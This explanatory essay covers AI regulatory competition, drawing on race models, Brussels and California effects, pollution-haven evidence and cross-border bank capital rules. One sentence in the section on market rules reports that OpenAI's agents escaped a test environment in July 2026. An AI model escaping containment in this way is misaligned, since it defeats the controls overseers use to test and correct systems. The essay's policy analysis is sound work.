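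Bradford argues that the stricter of two equally powerful regulators prevails when all five conditions hold, but the last two conditions rule out many cases. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) looked for a wider version of the California effect in American states' spending on pollution control from 1977 to 1994, and found that California played a minor role at best. This doesn't contradict Vogel's account of cars, because a factory that cleans up its smoke in California saves nothing by doing the same in Texas.

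### What a market rule can reach in AI

A host-country rule seems to suit AI products well. Customers can't easily move to another country to get a different chatbot, and a large bloc can fine a foreign company that sells there. The rule works less well for risks that arise before a product goes on sale, as when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026.

In the two-bloc model, we can suppose that training and internal use account for half the harm, half the cost of safety and half the competitive advantage from cutting safety. If only home governments regulate training and internal use, they still require a safety level of just 0.4 for those activities, while host-country rules raise product safety to 0.8. Each bloc then gets 34, halfway through the improvement from 28 to 40.

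A bloc could extend its rules to foreign developers by admitting only products whose developers had taken precautions during training. It would have to inspect laboratories abroad or trust someone else to inspect them. Even then, the condition would give the bloc no control over a system that the developer never wanted to sell in the bloc.

Rules on training apply where the training happens, and developers may be able to move it. Cañón Salazar, Tanaka and Thanassoulis (2024), in *Regulatory stringency as a competitive tool for financial centres*, study a similar problem in which two regulators compete for banks that can move. Each regulator wants stability and growth, and some banks that threaten to leave are bluffing. If one regulator cares much more about growth than the other, the cautious one lets it have the mobile banks, and both keep the standards they would choose if no bank could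 move. If their priorities are closer, both may cut standards to attract banks, though never as far as the banks would like.

The effect of pressure to promote growth therefore depends on which regulator faces it. If the more cautious regulator does, both compete harder and are more likely to set low standards. If the less cautious one does, the cautious regulator has less hope of attracting developers who can relocate, so it becomes stricter. For AI, though, a cautious country that let those developers go would still face the harm they cause across borders.

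Even for products, a developer can refuse to sell in a strict market. It will do so if complying costs more than it would earn there, so a small country has much less power to set strict rules than the EU. A threat to withhold a product can also lead officials to weaken a rule, as a factory owner's threat to leave can, because their citizens want the service. If the product stays out, people in the strict market lose its benefits but remain exposed to harm from its use elsewhere.

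A developer can also sell a safer version in the strict market and a riskier one everywhere else. Whether this is profitable depends on how the safeguard works. If the developer removes dangerous material before training, it would have to train a second model to offer a riskier version. It will probably sell the safer model everywhere, unless customers elsewhere would pay enough for what the safer one lacks. A filter that checks each request is easier to switch off by country. If the filter costs 1 cent per request and a separate version costs $5 million a year to maintain, switching the filter off saves money when customers in the lax markets send more than 500 million requests a year in total.

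The Brussels effect is therefore more likely to spread safeguards built into a model than those added around it. The effect depends on the developer wanting customers in the strict market, so it does not constrain a government that builds a system for its own use.

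## When governments want to win the race themselves

A government may weaken safety rules to attract or keep developers, or to stop a rival state from gaining a strategic lead. People often appeal to both motives at once, which makes them easy to confuse. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Anthropic's 2025 warning to the US government that energy shortages put America's technological leadership at risk because developers might have to move overseas.

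The second motive, unlike the first, doesn't depend on firms being able to leave or on officials believing they can. Even if no developer could move, a government could still fear that a rule would slow its own developers while its rival's continued at full speed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this fear by defining a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the rivalry between them. Suppose ψ is 1 and both states have a capability of 10. If a safety rule holds one state to 11 while the other reaches 12, the first state's security falls from 0 to −1, even though its capability has risen.

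Carruthers and Lamoreaux's first condition for a regulatory race is that firms move in response to rules. A race for strategic advantage doesn't depend on that condition, so even strong evidence that companies rarely move to escape regulation would give little reassurance about such a race.

The two-bloc model can include this motive by having a bloc lose 25 when its rival wins, on top of missing the prize of 100. Each extra 0.01 of safety then lowers a government's payoff by 0.1 directly and by 0.25 through a lower chance of winning. The government stops adding safety when 0.5(1 − s) = 0.35, at s = 0.3 instead of 0.4. A common authority would still choose 0.9, because one bloc loses whatever the level of safety. The benefit of a common rulebook to each bloc rises from 12.5 to 18.

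If the harm to a bloc from losing the race exceeds 37.5, its government wants less safety than the 0.25 its developer would choose without rules. Some American developers wanted more restraint than their government did in September 2026, when heads of leading labs backed a coordinated slowdown and President Trump rejected it. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he saw AI leadership as a contest with China. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes similar resistance in Congress. Rivalry may not be the whole explanation, since Trump and his allies also dismissed the labs' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

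Host-country rules nearly solve the problem when developers compete for customers. They help much less when governments want to win the race themselves, because a state can gain a strategic lead from a system it never sells.

### Deploying now or waiting

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states competing to be the first to deploy a powerful technology successfully. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. It can wait or deploy the most capable version it knows how to build. At level 2, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more capable version raises both the state's chance of winning and the risk of a disaster, which would also hurt its rival. If a deployment fails without causing a disaster, the race continues. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology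 and can win without risk.

Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e and a disaster is worth −1, where e is enmity, as in the race between teams. Here e is always below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

Suppose enmity is 0.9, one state is at level 2, the other is at level 1, and each has a 1 percent chance of moving up in any period. Each time the laggard deploys its technology, it has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. The leader's weaker version has a 13 percent chance of winning and only a 1 percent chance of disaster. If the laggard waits, it will almost certainly lose, which is nearly as bad for it as a disaster, so it deploys. Under the model's rules, the race then has a 41 percent chance of ending in disaster.

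If the laggard catches up to level 2, it can use the same careful version as the leader, and the chance of disaster falls to 7 percent. At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard doesn't gamble, and the risk is about 7 percent whether or not it catches up. A laggard whose technology almost never works also holds back, however hostile it is. The most dangerous rival is therefore a hostile one that is behind but still has some chance of winning by cutting corners.

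Armstrong and colleagues found that close races were the most dangerous when everyone knew everyone's capabilities. In their model, a team can only become safer by giving up some performance, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that catches up can achieve the same performance more safely. Stafford and colleagues caution against concluding from this that helping a hostile laggard is generally justified. Reducing enmity is a better aim, because in their model it never increases the risk and often reduces it.

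### How safer technology can raise the risk

People sometimes take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which is called risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues find that states can do the same, and that the extra risks can outweigh the original safety improvement.

In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is a level ahead, and the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster each time a state deploys it at level 2. If deploying the most capable version carries a 25 percent risk, both states can be willing to wait, and to use only the weaker version if they draw level. The chance that the race ends in disaster is then about 4 percent. If researchers reduce the risk of the most capable version to 16 percent, both states deploy it immediately, and the chance of disaster rises to about 17 percent. Further improvements would help, but even if the risk per deployment fell to 5 percent,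 the race would be slightly more dangerous than before the research began.

Safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states may already be using the riskiest version. In this example, two evenly matched states can settle for the weaker version once the risk of the stronger one exceeds about 21 percent. At an enmity of 0.6, the risk has to exceed about 34 percent before they can do so.

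Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have held back from using partly because a mistake could kill civilians or escalate a crisis. Modest safety improvements might persuade governments to deploy them while they are still dangerous. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes wait to share their findings until the risk has fallen a long way, or work on making less powerful versions safer.

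This is a poor argument against safety rules. A rule that barred both states from using the most capable version until its risk fell below 3 percent would stop them from deploying that version in response to a partial improvement.

### What states know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the best performance always wins, and more information about rivals usually increases the danger. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model to two states whose success also depends on luck. A number called decisiveness sets how much a lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65 percent when it is 6 and 88 percent when it is 20.

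When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety to get ahead. If decisiveness is low, meaning that luck matters a great deal, a small gain in performance isn't worth much extra danger even in a close race, so openness makes the race safer overall. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Armstrong and colleagues' result that openness increases the danger is therefore correct for highly decisive races but not for all races.

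Decisiveness probably increases as a technology gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long the bomb would take, and it sharply increased funding. If AI follows this pattern, openness between states will be most useful early on and may become dangerous near the end.

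Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show the harm done by secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and America began a rapid build-up. In 1961, America learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. But it went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so learning the truth wasn't enough to end the race.

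States can also use information to enforce restraint, but this model leaves that out because each state chooses only once. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that can stop developing a dangerous technology at any time. They go too far even when they can observe each other perfectly, and further still when their information is out of date. Fudenberg and Koh similarly found that hidden progress makes pacing harder. So whether two governments should reveal more depends partly on whether they can respond to what they learn before the race ends.

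A race is also more dangerous if the eventual loser can cause a disaster during its own tests. Each state then controls only part of the danger, so it has less reason to be careful. The loser of an AI race seems likely to pose this risk, since an accident can happen in any laboratory that trains a powerful system.

### A dilemma or a problem of trust

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a simpler model to examine when two governments could agree to slow down. They assume that exactly one of two countries will build AGI first. The outcome is worth A to that country and B to the other. Each chooses normal or accelerated development, and if either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that develops normally while its rival accelerates has a probability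 x, below one half, of being first.

A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of being first. If this gain is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, neither wants to accelerate as long as it trusts the other not to. For example, suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so the gain is 16. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

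| Cost of the added danger | This country's choice | Rival develops normally | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Normal | 60 | 34 |
| 10 | Accelerated | 66 | 50 |
| 20 | Normal | 60 | 24 |
| 20 | Accelerated | 56 | 40 |

When the cost is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. When it is 20, each country prefers to develop normally if the other does, but will accelerate if it expects the other to. Inspections could then be enough to sustain an agreement, because neither government wants to break it if the other complies. In a prisoner's dilemma, governments also need to change the payoffs, for instance by sharing more of the benefits of AGI with the country that comes second.

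Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives. With a cost of 10, a country still gains 6 by accelerating alone. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, normal development has to yield at least 0.67 more per round to outweigh that gain. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to yield at least 6 more. So an agreement becomes harder to sustain as governments come to believe that AGI is near.

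In the model, a country whose rival has already accelerated always does better to accelerate too, because the rival's haste already creates the full cost c and joining in adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this result could change if a second accelerating country added to the risk. With AI, a second country probably would add to the risk, and a careful country could then have a selfish reason to hold back even against a reckless rival.

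### The argument for deregulating to win

In June 2026, David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", warned that overregulation could cost America its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* rejects three premises behind this kind of argument: that safety rules slow development enough to matter, that the extra speed from removing them would produce a lasting lead, and that this lead would bring more security than the rules would have provided.

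*Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes the claim that rules slow development, arguing that good regulation can speed up innovation. After a 1992 law and later reforms, the median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. A British scheme that let financial companies test products under supervision cut the average time to authorisation by 40 percent. But these figures compare faster regulation with slower regulation, and the alternative in an AI race may be no review at all.

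The article reports that Chinese rules delayed Baidu's chatbot by roughly six months, but that most leading Chinese models cleared review within weeks once the paperwork was standardized. If Sacks is right about America's lead, a six-month delay would use up most or all of it, while a three-week delay would hardly matter. The Chinese rules also weaken the claim that America's main rival is developing AI without regulation.

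The article questions whether speed gives a lasting lead, because AI knowledge spreads quickly through published research, leaks and people changing jobs. On one popular ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Supporters of deregulation answer that a leader can protect its position with expensive data centres, controls on chip exports, and customers who find it hard to switch. Sacks's estimate suggests that the gap hadn't disappeared by 2026. A country can also stay six months ahead for years if both sides keep advancing.

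If a follower can usually catch up within months, a country slowed by its safety rules should be able to as well. Speed matters much more if the first country to reach some point can prevent the others from ever catching up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats this possibility as a key issue and warns that fear of falling behind could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

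One argument for racing is that a lead brings security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, both argued that democracies needed to develop AGI before authoritarian states. A clear lead might also deter an attack. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* objects that unregulated AI would give adversaries better tools for disinformation, make biological weapons easier to build, and leave everyone with systems that nobody can control.

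*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race also make it dangerous. If superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put their own survival first, then states have a reason to race, but the losing side also has a reason to attack before its rival gains that advantage. A race therefore raises the risk of war between great powers.

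The best reply is that the rival may race anyway. A country that held back would then face danger from both the rival's accidents and the rival's victory. A country that wants to race could also argue that a large lead would give it time to be careful later, as it does for teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model. This reply has some force, but it depends on how much danger the second racer adds, and it gives no reason to refuse an agreement that would slow both countries. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries, yet by September 2026 he was calling for companies to slow down.

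The first of the three premises is true of some rules, and the other two depend mainly on whether a short lead could be decisive. The argument is therefore much too broad as a case against safety rules in general. It is more plausible against a rule that would delay the most advanced systems for many months while a hostile rival was close behind.

### When a country can keep its rules

A domestic rulebook is easiest to keep when it barely slows development. In the version of the two-bloc model where losing carries an extra penalty of 25, halving the effect of safety on the chance of winning raises the standard each government chooses from 0.3 to 0.55. Rules for AI in hospitals or hiring may have almost no effect on who builds the most powerful system first. Rules that require developers to protect their models from theft could even help a country keep its lead.

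Low enmity also helps, because a government has less to fear if its rival wins. Stafford and colleagues doubt that Britain would take serious risks to build a new weapon before America did.

A government with a large lead can accept some delay. In the type of contest Emery-Xu and colleagues use, a small loss of speed costs a state with a 95 percent chance of winning only about a fifth as many percentage points as it costs a state in an even race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing whether to race or pause, and the outcome also depends on the size of the lead. But a lead gives less protection against a hostile state that is behind and can still gamble.

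The leader might persuade such a laggard to stop racing by sharing some of its technology. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. Regular payments may not work, because the leader could stop paying once the laggard had fallen too far behind to resume the race. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small, because a leader that is far ahead has no need to make a deal and a laggard that has nearly caught up may prefer to try to win.

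## What pollution havens show about moving to lax rules

AI rules are too new to show how often strict ones would drive developers abroad. But environmental rules have differed between places for decades, and economists have spent much of that time studying whether factories leave because of them.

Economists call it a pollution haven effect when a place tightens its rules and some trade or investment shifts to places with weaker ones. An example would be American paper mills losing 2 percent of their sales to foreign competitors because of a new rule. The pollution haven hypothesis is a much stronger claim. It holds that weak rules decide where dirty industry goes, so that as trade gets cheaper, polluters gather in the countries that regulate least. It predicts that paper-making would move to the laxest country even if that country had few trees. Taylor (2004), in *Unbundling the Pollution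 Haven Hypothesis*, calls the hypothesis one of the most hotly debated predictions in international economics.

### Why early studies found so little

For a long time, researchers struggled to find even the effect. Adam Jaffe and colleagues surveyed the field in 1995 and concluded that environmental rules imposed large costs on polluters but had not appreciably changed patterns of trade, according to *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005).

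One reason is that regions with heavy industry have more pollution, and so more reason to regulate, which puts strict rules and dirty factories in the same place. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, show how a simple comparison can mislead. The 20 American manufacturing sectors with the highest pollution-control costs spent 4.8 percent of their value added on them, and the 20 with the lowest spent 0.12 percent. Net imports (imports minus exports) from Canada were higher in the high-cost sectors, while net imports from Mexico were, if anything, higher in the low-cost ones. The likelier explanation is that Canada has natural resources, which dirty industries process, and Mexico has cheap labour, which suits cleaner ones. The simple comparison would instead suggest that American rules were driving dirty production to Canada, a rich country with strict rules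 of its own, and leaving Mexico with the cleaner work.

The usual measure of how strict regulation is, a sector's spending on pollution control as a share of its value added, also falls when polluters leave. Suppose a sector contains two industries, each with value added of 100. One spends 10 on pollution control and the other 2, so the sector spends 6 percent. A stricter rule raises these amounts to 14 and 3, or 8.5 percent. If the dirtier industry then shuts down and customers buy from abroad, the sector spends only 3 percent. A researcher would see imports rise while the cost of regulation appeared to fall, even though the rule had become stricter.

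Levinson and Taylor dealt with the first problem by comparing changes instead of levels, using American trade with Canada and Mexico in about 130 sectors from 1977 to 1986. Canada had its forests throughout that period, so the forests cannot explain why imports grew faster in one sector than in another. For the second problem, the economists needed something that changed a sector's regulatory costs without otherwise affecting its trade. Because American states make much of the country's environmental policy, they predicted each sector's costs from incomes and from other sectors' pollution in the states where it operated. For example, a furniture maker may face new rules because chemical plants are growing nearby, and that growth has no direct effect on furniture imports.

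For each percentage point of value added that a sector had to spend on pollution control, net imports from Mexico rose by 0.14 percent of the sector's American shipments, and net imports from Canada rose by 0.79 percent. For the average sector, rising costs over the period added $14 million to net imports from Mexico and $79 million to those from Canada, about a tenth of the growth in trade. The size of the effect is uncertain because the predictors fail a standard test of whether they affect trade only through regulation. In alternative versions, the estimate ranges from 0.08 to 0.30 for Mexico and from 0.57 to 1.73 for Canada. *Pollution Havens* (2022) lists four studies of American trade, including the one that produced these estimates, that all find that higher pollution control costs raise net imports.

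The evidence for the pollution haven hypothesis is much weaker than the evidence for the pollution haven effect. American manufacturing shifted toward cleaner industries while tariffs were falling, but Ederington, Levinson and Minier found in separate work that imports became cleaner too. If freer trade had been sending dirty industries abroad, imports should have become dirtier. The tariff cuts also didn't hit polluting industries especially hard. An industry can lose some business to countries with weaker rules and still stay mostly where it is, because regulation is only one of its costs and rich countries have plenty of the capital that dirty industries tend to need.

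### What makes an industry easy to move

In *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, Ederington and colleagues followed 382 American industries from 1978 to 1992. On average across all the industries, a 20 percent rise in pollution-control costs went with a rise in net imports of less than 1 percent. But when they separated rich trading partners from poorer ones, higher costs had no clear effect on trade with the rich countries, which mostly had similar standards to America's, but raised net imports from the poorer ones.

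The economists then measured how hard each industry was to move, using its shipping costs, its building costs and how closely its plants cluster. Cement is expensive to ship, so its makers have to stay near their customers. Pulp mills need costly buildings that can't be moved. Carpet mills cluster together and may lose something by leaving. Among industries that scored low on all three measures, a 10 percent rise in pollution-control costs went with a 3.2 percent rise in net imports. Among those that scored high on all three, it went with a 0.4 percent rise. Building costs explained most of the difference and were the only measure that stayed statistically significant when the economists tested all three together.

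The low cost of pollution control doesn't seem to fully explain the weak results of early studies. It averaged only about 1 percent of what these industries spent on materials, but if that were the whole explanation, the industries with the highest pollution control costs should have been the most sensitive to a further rise. They seemed to be less sensitive, and the difference mostly vanished once Ederington and colleagues accounted for how easily each industry could move. The dirtiest industries are often the hardest to move, which helps countries that want to regulate them.

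Recycling car batteries is an exception. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit on lead in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico kept its limit at 1.5. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) tracks what followed in both countries. Airborne lead fell by 44 percent around the American plants that had to change to meet the new limit, most of them battery recyclers, relative to places that already met it. Exports of used batteries to Mexico were flat from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled by the end of 2014. Value added at Mexican recycling plants grew by 243 percent between 2008 and 2013, after growing by 62 percent in the previous five years. In comparable Mexican industries it shrank slightly over the later period.

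The pollution seems to have moved to Mexico with the batteries. Tanaka and colleagues compared babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with those whose mothers lived two to four miles away, before and after the American rule changed. Near the plants, the share of babies weighing less than 2.5 kilograms rose by 2 percentage points, from 9.5 percent. In hospitals run by the Ministry of Health, which mostly treat poorer families, it rose by 4.8 points, from 12.8 percent, while other hospitals showed no clear effect. Nobody systematically measured airborne lead outside Mexico City in those years, so the evidence linking the change to lead is its timing and the mothers' distance from the plants. Still, it is hard to think of another reason why low birth weight would have become more common near these plants at that time.

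One estimate put the cost of meeting the new American limit at $9.6 million a year for 14 plants, or less than $700,000 each. An industry can apparently move to avoid a fairly modest cost if moving is cheap. Trucks can carry both the used batteries and the recovered lead, and Mexico already had recycling plants. But most of the American industry stayed. Its output of recycled lead fell by 13 percent between 2007 and 2014, and 10 of its 15 plants were still operating at the end of that period.

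Tanaka and colleagues accept that batteries may be unusual. They cite seven reviews from 2004 to 2021, which report that regulation has some effect on trade and investment but find little direct evidence that dirty production has moved from rich countries to poor ones. The World Bank went further in 2020, writing that "this has not happened" about polluters fleeing to developing countries. The battery study shows that this claim was too sweeping, though a study of one industry can't establish how common such moves are.

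### Whether governments respond

A regulatory race also requires governments to shape their rules around such moves, and Mexico did not obviously do so. It left its air standard unchanged while the recyclers expanded. After reports and press coverage of the danger, it tightened regulation with emission rules for lead recyclers, which it proposed in April 2014 and brought into force the following January.

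The best evidence on how governments react to each other comes from American states. A state's strictness would follow its competitors' in a race to the top as well as in a race to the bottom, so telling the two apart requires knowing which competitors the state responds to.

| Pattern | When competitors are laxer | When competitors are stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | The state loosens | No response |
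| Race to the top | No response | The state tightens |
| Imitation in both directions | The state loosens | The state tightens |

*Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (Konisky, 2007) reviews the attempts to tell these apart, which reached different conclusions. Fredriksson and Millimet, who also studied California, looked in 2002 at what manufacturers spent on pollution control in competing states. States responded to neighbours within two years and to more distant states within five. But they responded only to competitors that had started out stricter, which looks like a race to the top. Levinson repeated the analysis to see whether competition intensified in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration gave states more control over environmental policy, and found no convincing evidence that it had.

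Neal Woods found in 2006 that states cut back their enforcement of federal mining rules when they were enforcing more than their competitors, but made no change when they were enforcing less. *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky 2007) studied how states enforced federal air, water and hazardous-waste laws from 1985 to 2000. States clearly responded to their economic competitors, but in both directions, so the evidence supported a race to the top about as well as a race to the bottom.

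Konisky then tested for a race among the states with the most to lose, which the average could have masked. States with small, slow-growing or heavily polluting economies, or with industries that could easily leave, ought to feel the most pressure. Only small size made any difference, and the evidence for that was modest. In several tests, the only states that responded were those that should have felt little pressure in theory.

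The newest study shifts the evidence back toward a race to the bottom. In *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods examined 35 years of state enforcement of federal air-pollution and surface-mining rules and found robust evidence of the lopsided pattern in the first row of the table. For mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. The study deserves more weight than the earlier null results because it covers a much longer period and one of its authors had previously found little sign of a race. It shows how states behave, but it doesn't show that their residents would have preferred stricter enforcement.

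All these states were enforcing federal law, so a shared legal minimum did not stop them competing over how strictly to enforce it. Fredriksson, List and Millimet (2003) point out in *Chasing the Smokestack* that a state may also respond to a neighbour's lax pollution rules with lower taxes or more public spending, while most tests look at only one policy. Finding no response in one policy therefore doesn't prove that governments aren't competing.

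State control can also do damage without a race to the bottom, because a state has less reason to protect water that is about to flow out of it. Under the Clean Water Act, some American states run their own water-pollution programmes. *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies* (2005) estimates that this makes rivers downstream of those states 4 percent dirtier, which costs the people living there $17 million a year.

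### What could move in AI

A large AI data centre resembles a pulp mill in that it is expensive, can't be moved abroad, and needs power that another country may not have to spare. Researchers cluster together as carpet makers do, and their families and visas can also make moving harder. A trained model is far easier to ship than used batteries because it consists of numbers, called weights. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which a line carrying 10 gigabits a second can send abroad in under half an hour.

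| What could move | Cost of moving it | Rules the developer might escape |
|---|---|---|
| An existing data centre | Very high | Rules on computing done in the country |
| The next data centre | Lower, if another country has enough power | The same rules, for future systems |
| Research staff | High | Rules on research and internal testing |
| The place of incorporation | Low, apart from tax | Rules that bind only local companies |
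| Training on rented computers | Low, unless governments control remote access to chips | Rules on training done in the country |
| A finished model's weights | Close to nothing | Rules on where a model runs |

A developer needs only one affordable way to avoid a rule. Suppose a training rule costs it $50 million a year. Abandoning a $10 billion data centre and losing even a tenth of its value would cost as much as 20 years of compliance. But if the developer spends $1 billion a year on computing for training, and rented computers abroad cost 3 percent more, it can avoid the rule for $30 million a year without moving its staff or headquarters. A government that looked only at the data centre would think the developer couldn't afford to avoid the rule. A host-country rule on training would prevent a developer from avoiding it this way only if the developer wanted the country's customers.

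Fortunately, the dirtiest manufacturing industries were often the least mobile. Training the most capable AI systems is probably also the hardest to move, because it needs the most computing power and few places can supply it. After training, however, a dangerous model is as easy to copy as a harmless one. Rules that apply before and during training are therefore more likely to hold than rules about where a finished model runs.

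The pollution figures may also understate how strongly AI developers would react. Pollution control was a small part of most manufacturers' costs, whereas a safety rule that delays a release by several months could let rivals overtake a developer. However, Ederington and colleagues note that firms with expensive plants have little reason to move for a difference in rules that they expect to disappear. Governments are still rewriting their AI rules, so a developer that built a data centre somewhere for its lax rules might see them tightened before construction finished.

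AI differs from pollution most in where the harm falls. The damage from Mexican recycling was concentrated within about two miles of the plants, so Americans had cleaner air once the work had left. Leakage is the part of a rule's benefit that is lost because the regulated activity grows elsewhere. There was little leakage for the American public, but there could be a great deal with AI. Suppose a developer's system causes expected harm of 40 under lax rules and 10 under strict ones, and country A tightens its rules.

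| Harm to people in A | Before the rule | Developer complies | Developer moves to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harm stays where the developer operates | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Half the harm crosses the border | 20 | 5 | 20 |

If the developer leaves, A loses the jobs. When the harm is local, A is safer than if the developer had stayed and complied, but when half the harm crosses the border, A is no safer than before. A can't easily recover the loss with a border charge, like those on the carbon in imported goods, if the harm arrives without any imports.

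The effect of one departure depends on how the developers' risks combine. If ten such developers operate in A and all stay and comply, total harm in both countries falls from 400 to 100. If one leaves and the other nine comply, it falls to 130. The rule still delivers nine-tenths of its benefit, so a modest pollution haven effect would be no reason to give it up. But in Polborn's model of a catastrophe, where the danger depends only on the least careful competitor, one developer that leaves and carries on as before can cancel the whole benefit. Evidence that most firms don't move is therefore reassuring about ordinary accidents, but much less so about disasters that any one developer could cause.

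## What banks do when capital rules differ

Banks can respond to differences between countries' rules more easily than manufacturers can, because money is easier to move across borders than a factory. The first Basel agreement, which regulators from the main financial centres reached in 1988, set banks' capital requirement, the equity they must have behind their lending, at 8 percent of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. A bank with 100 in ordinary business loans therefore needs 8 in equity. If borrowers fail to repay 12, the shareholders lose the 8 and others, such as depositors, taxpayers or other banks, lose the remaining 4. The harm often spreads abroad, because a foreign bank that lent to the failed one may get into trouble itself, and a struggling parent bank may cut lending by its subsidiaries in other countries.

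### Where the money goes

In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) tracked the claims (loans and investments) that banks from 26 mostly rich countries held on 120 countries from 1996 to 2007, and compared their growth with surveys of each country's banking rules. Claims grew faster when the bank's home country was strict and the receiving country was lax. Other things equal, claims on the country with the fewest restrictions on bank activities grew 2.25 percentage points a year faster than claims on the country with the most, a large gap given average growth of 2.89 percent. Claims also tended to grow more slowly where the receiving country had strict capital rules or independent supervisors.

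The flows could also be causing the differences in rules, because a government may change its rules when money arrives or leaves. Houston and colleagues tried to account for this in several ways, including comparing changes in rules with changes in flows, and the pattern held. In separate data on 301 large banks, they also found that banks from strict countries were more likely to open branches or subsidiaries in countries with lighter rules.

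But lax rules attracted much more money when the receiving country also had an advanced economy and strong legal protection for property and lenders, so a poor country with weak courts couldn't expect much from deregulation alone. Most countries also tightened their restrictions on banks' activities between 1999 and 2006, even though money was flowing towards laxer places. Firms therefore moved in response to rules, which is one of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's two conditions for a regulatory race, but governments did not generally respond by loosening those rules. Competition might still have kept governments from tightening them further.

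### What strict rules at home do abroad

A bank that faces strict rules at home might become careful everywhere, or take risks abroad that it can't take at home. Ongena, Popov and Udell (2011), in *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play*, looked for both effects in 16 countries in central and eastern Europe, where western banks own much of the banking industry. They used surveys of 9,617 firms and mapped bank branches in 1,976 towns and villages.

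The study compared places within the same country. In the Czech Republic, for example, the three leading banks have parents in Austria, Belgium and France. The Belgian-owned bank may dominate one town and the Austrian-owned bank another, so firms in the two towns can face different lenders even though Czech rules apply in both. The study measured risky lending by looking at credit to firms without externally audited accounts, whose finances are harder to check.

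Banks whose home countries restricted their activities more tightly lent more readily to unaudited firms. Moving from a set of banks at the 25th percentile of restriction to one at the 75th lowered an unaudited firm's probability of being unable to get credit by 6.9 percent, but made no clear difference to audited firms.

The evidence is much weaker for capital rules. They had no significant effect in the main test, and where they did seem to encourage risky lending abroad, it was mainly among banks with weak supervision at home. In the published version of the study, Ongena and colleagues conclude that capital requirements matter "to a lesser degree" than restrictions on banks' activities. Rules that shielded banks from competition at home were associated with more careful lending abroad. The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that banks look for risk abroad when regulation cuts into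 their profits at home.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence of harm. The economists couldn't see which bank lent to which firm, so they assumed that firms borrow locally. About half the firms in the sample had no audit, so some of the lending the economists classed as risky may have been useful credit for sound small businesses.

In *Cross-border banking, intragroup exposures and risk-taking*, Cuijpers and Vlahu (2026) show in a model that when regulators relax limits on lending within a banking group, the parent can also take more risk at home by drawing on its foreign affiliates' resources.

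### How much lending escapes a tighter rule

The best measurement of leakage comes from Britain, because its Financial Services Authority used to set a separate capital requirement for each bank and change it over time. The requirements ranged from 8 to 23 percent. The regulator based them mostly on how a bank was organised and run, not on its recent lending, so the effects of the requirements are easier to isolate.

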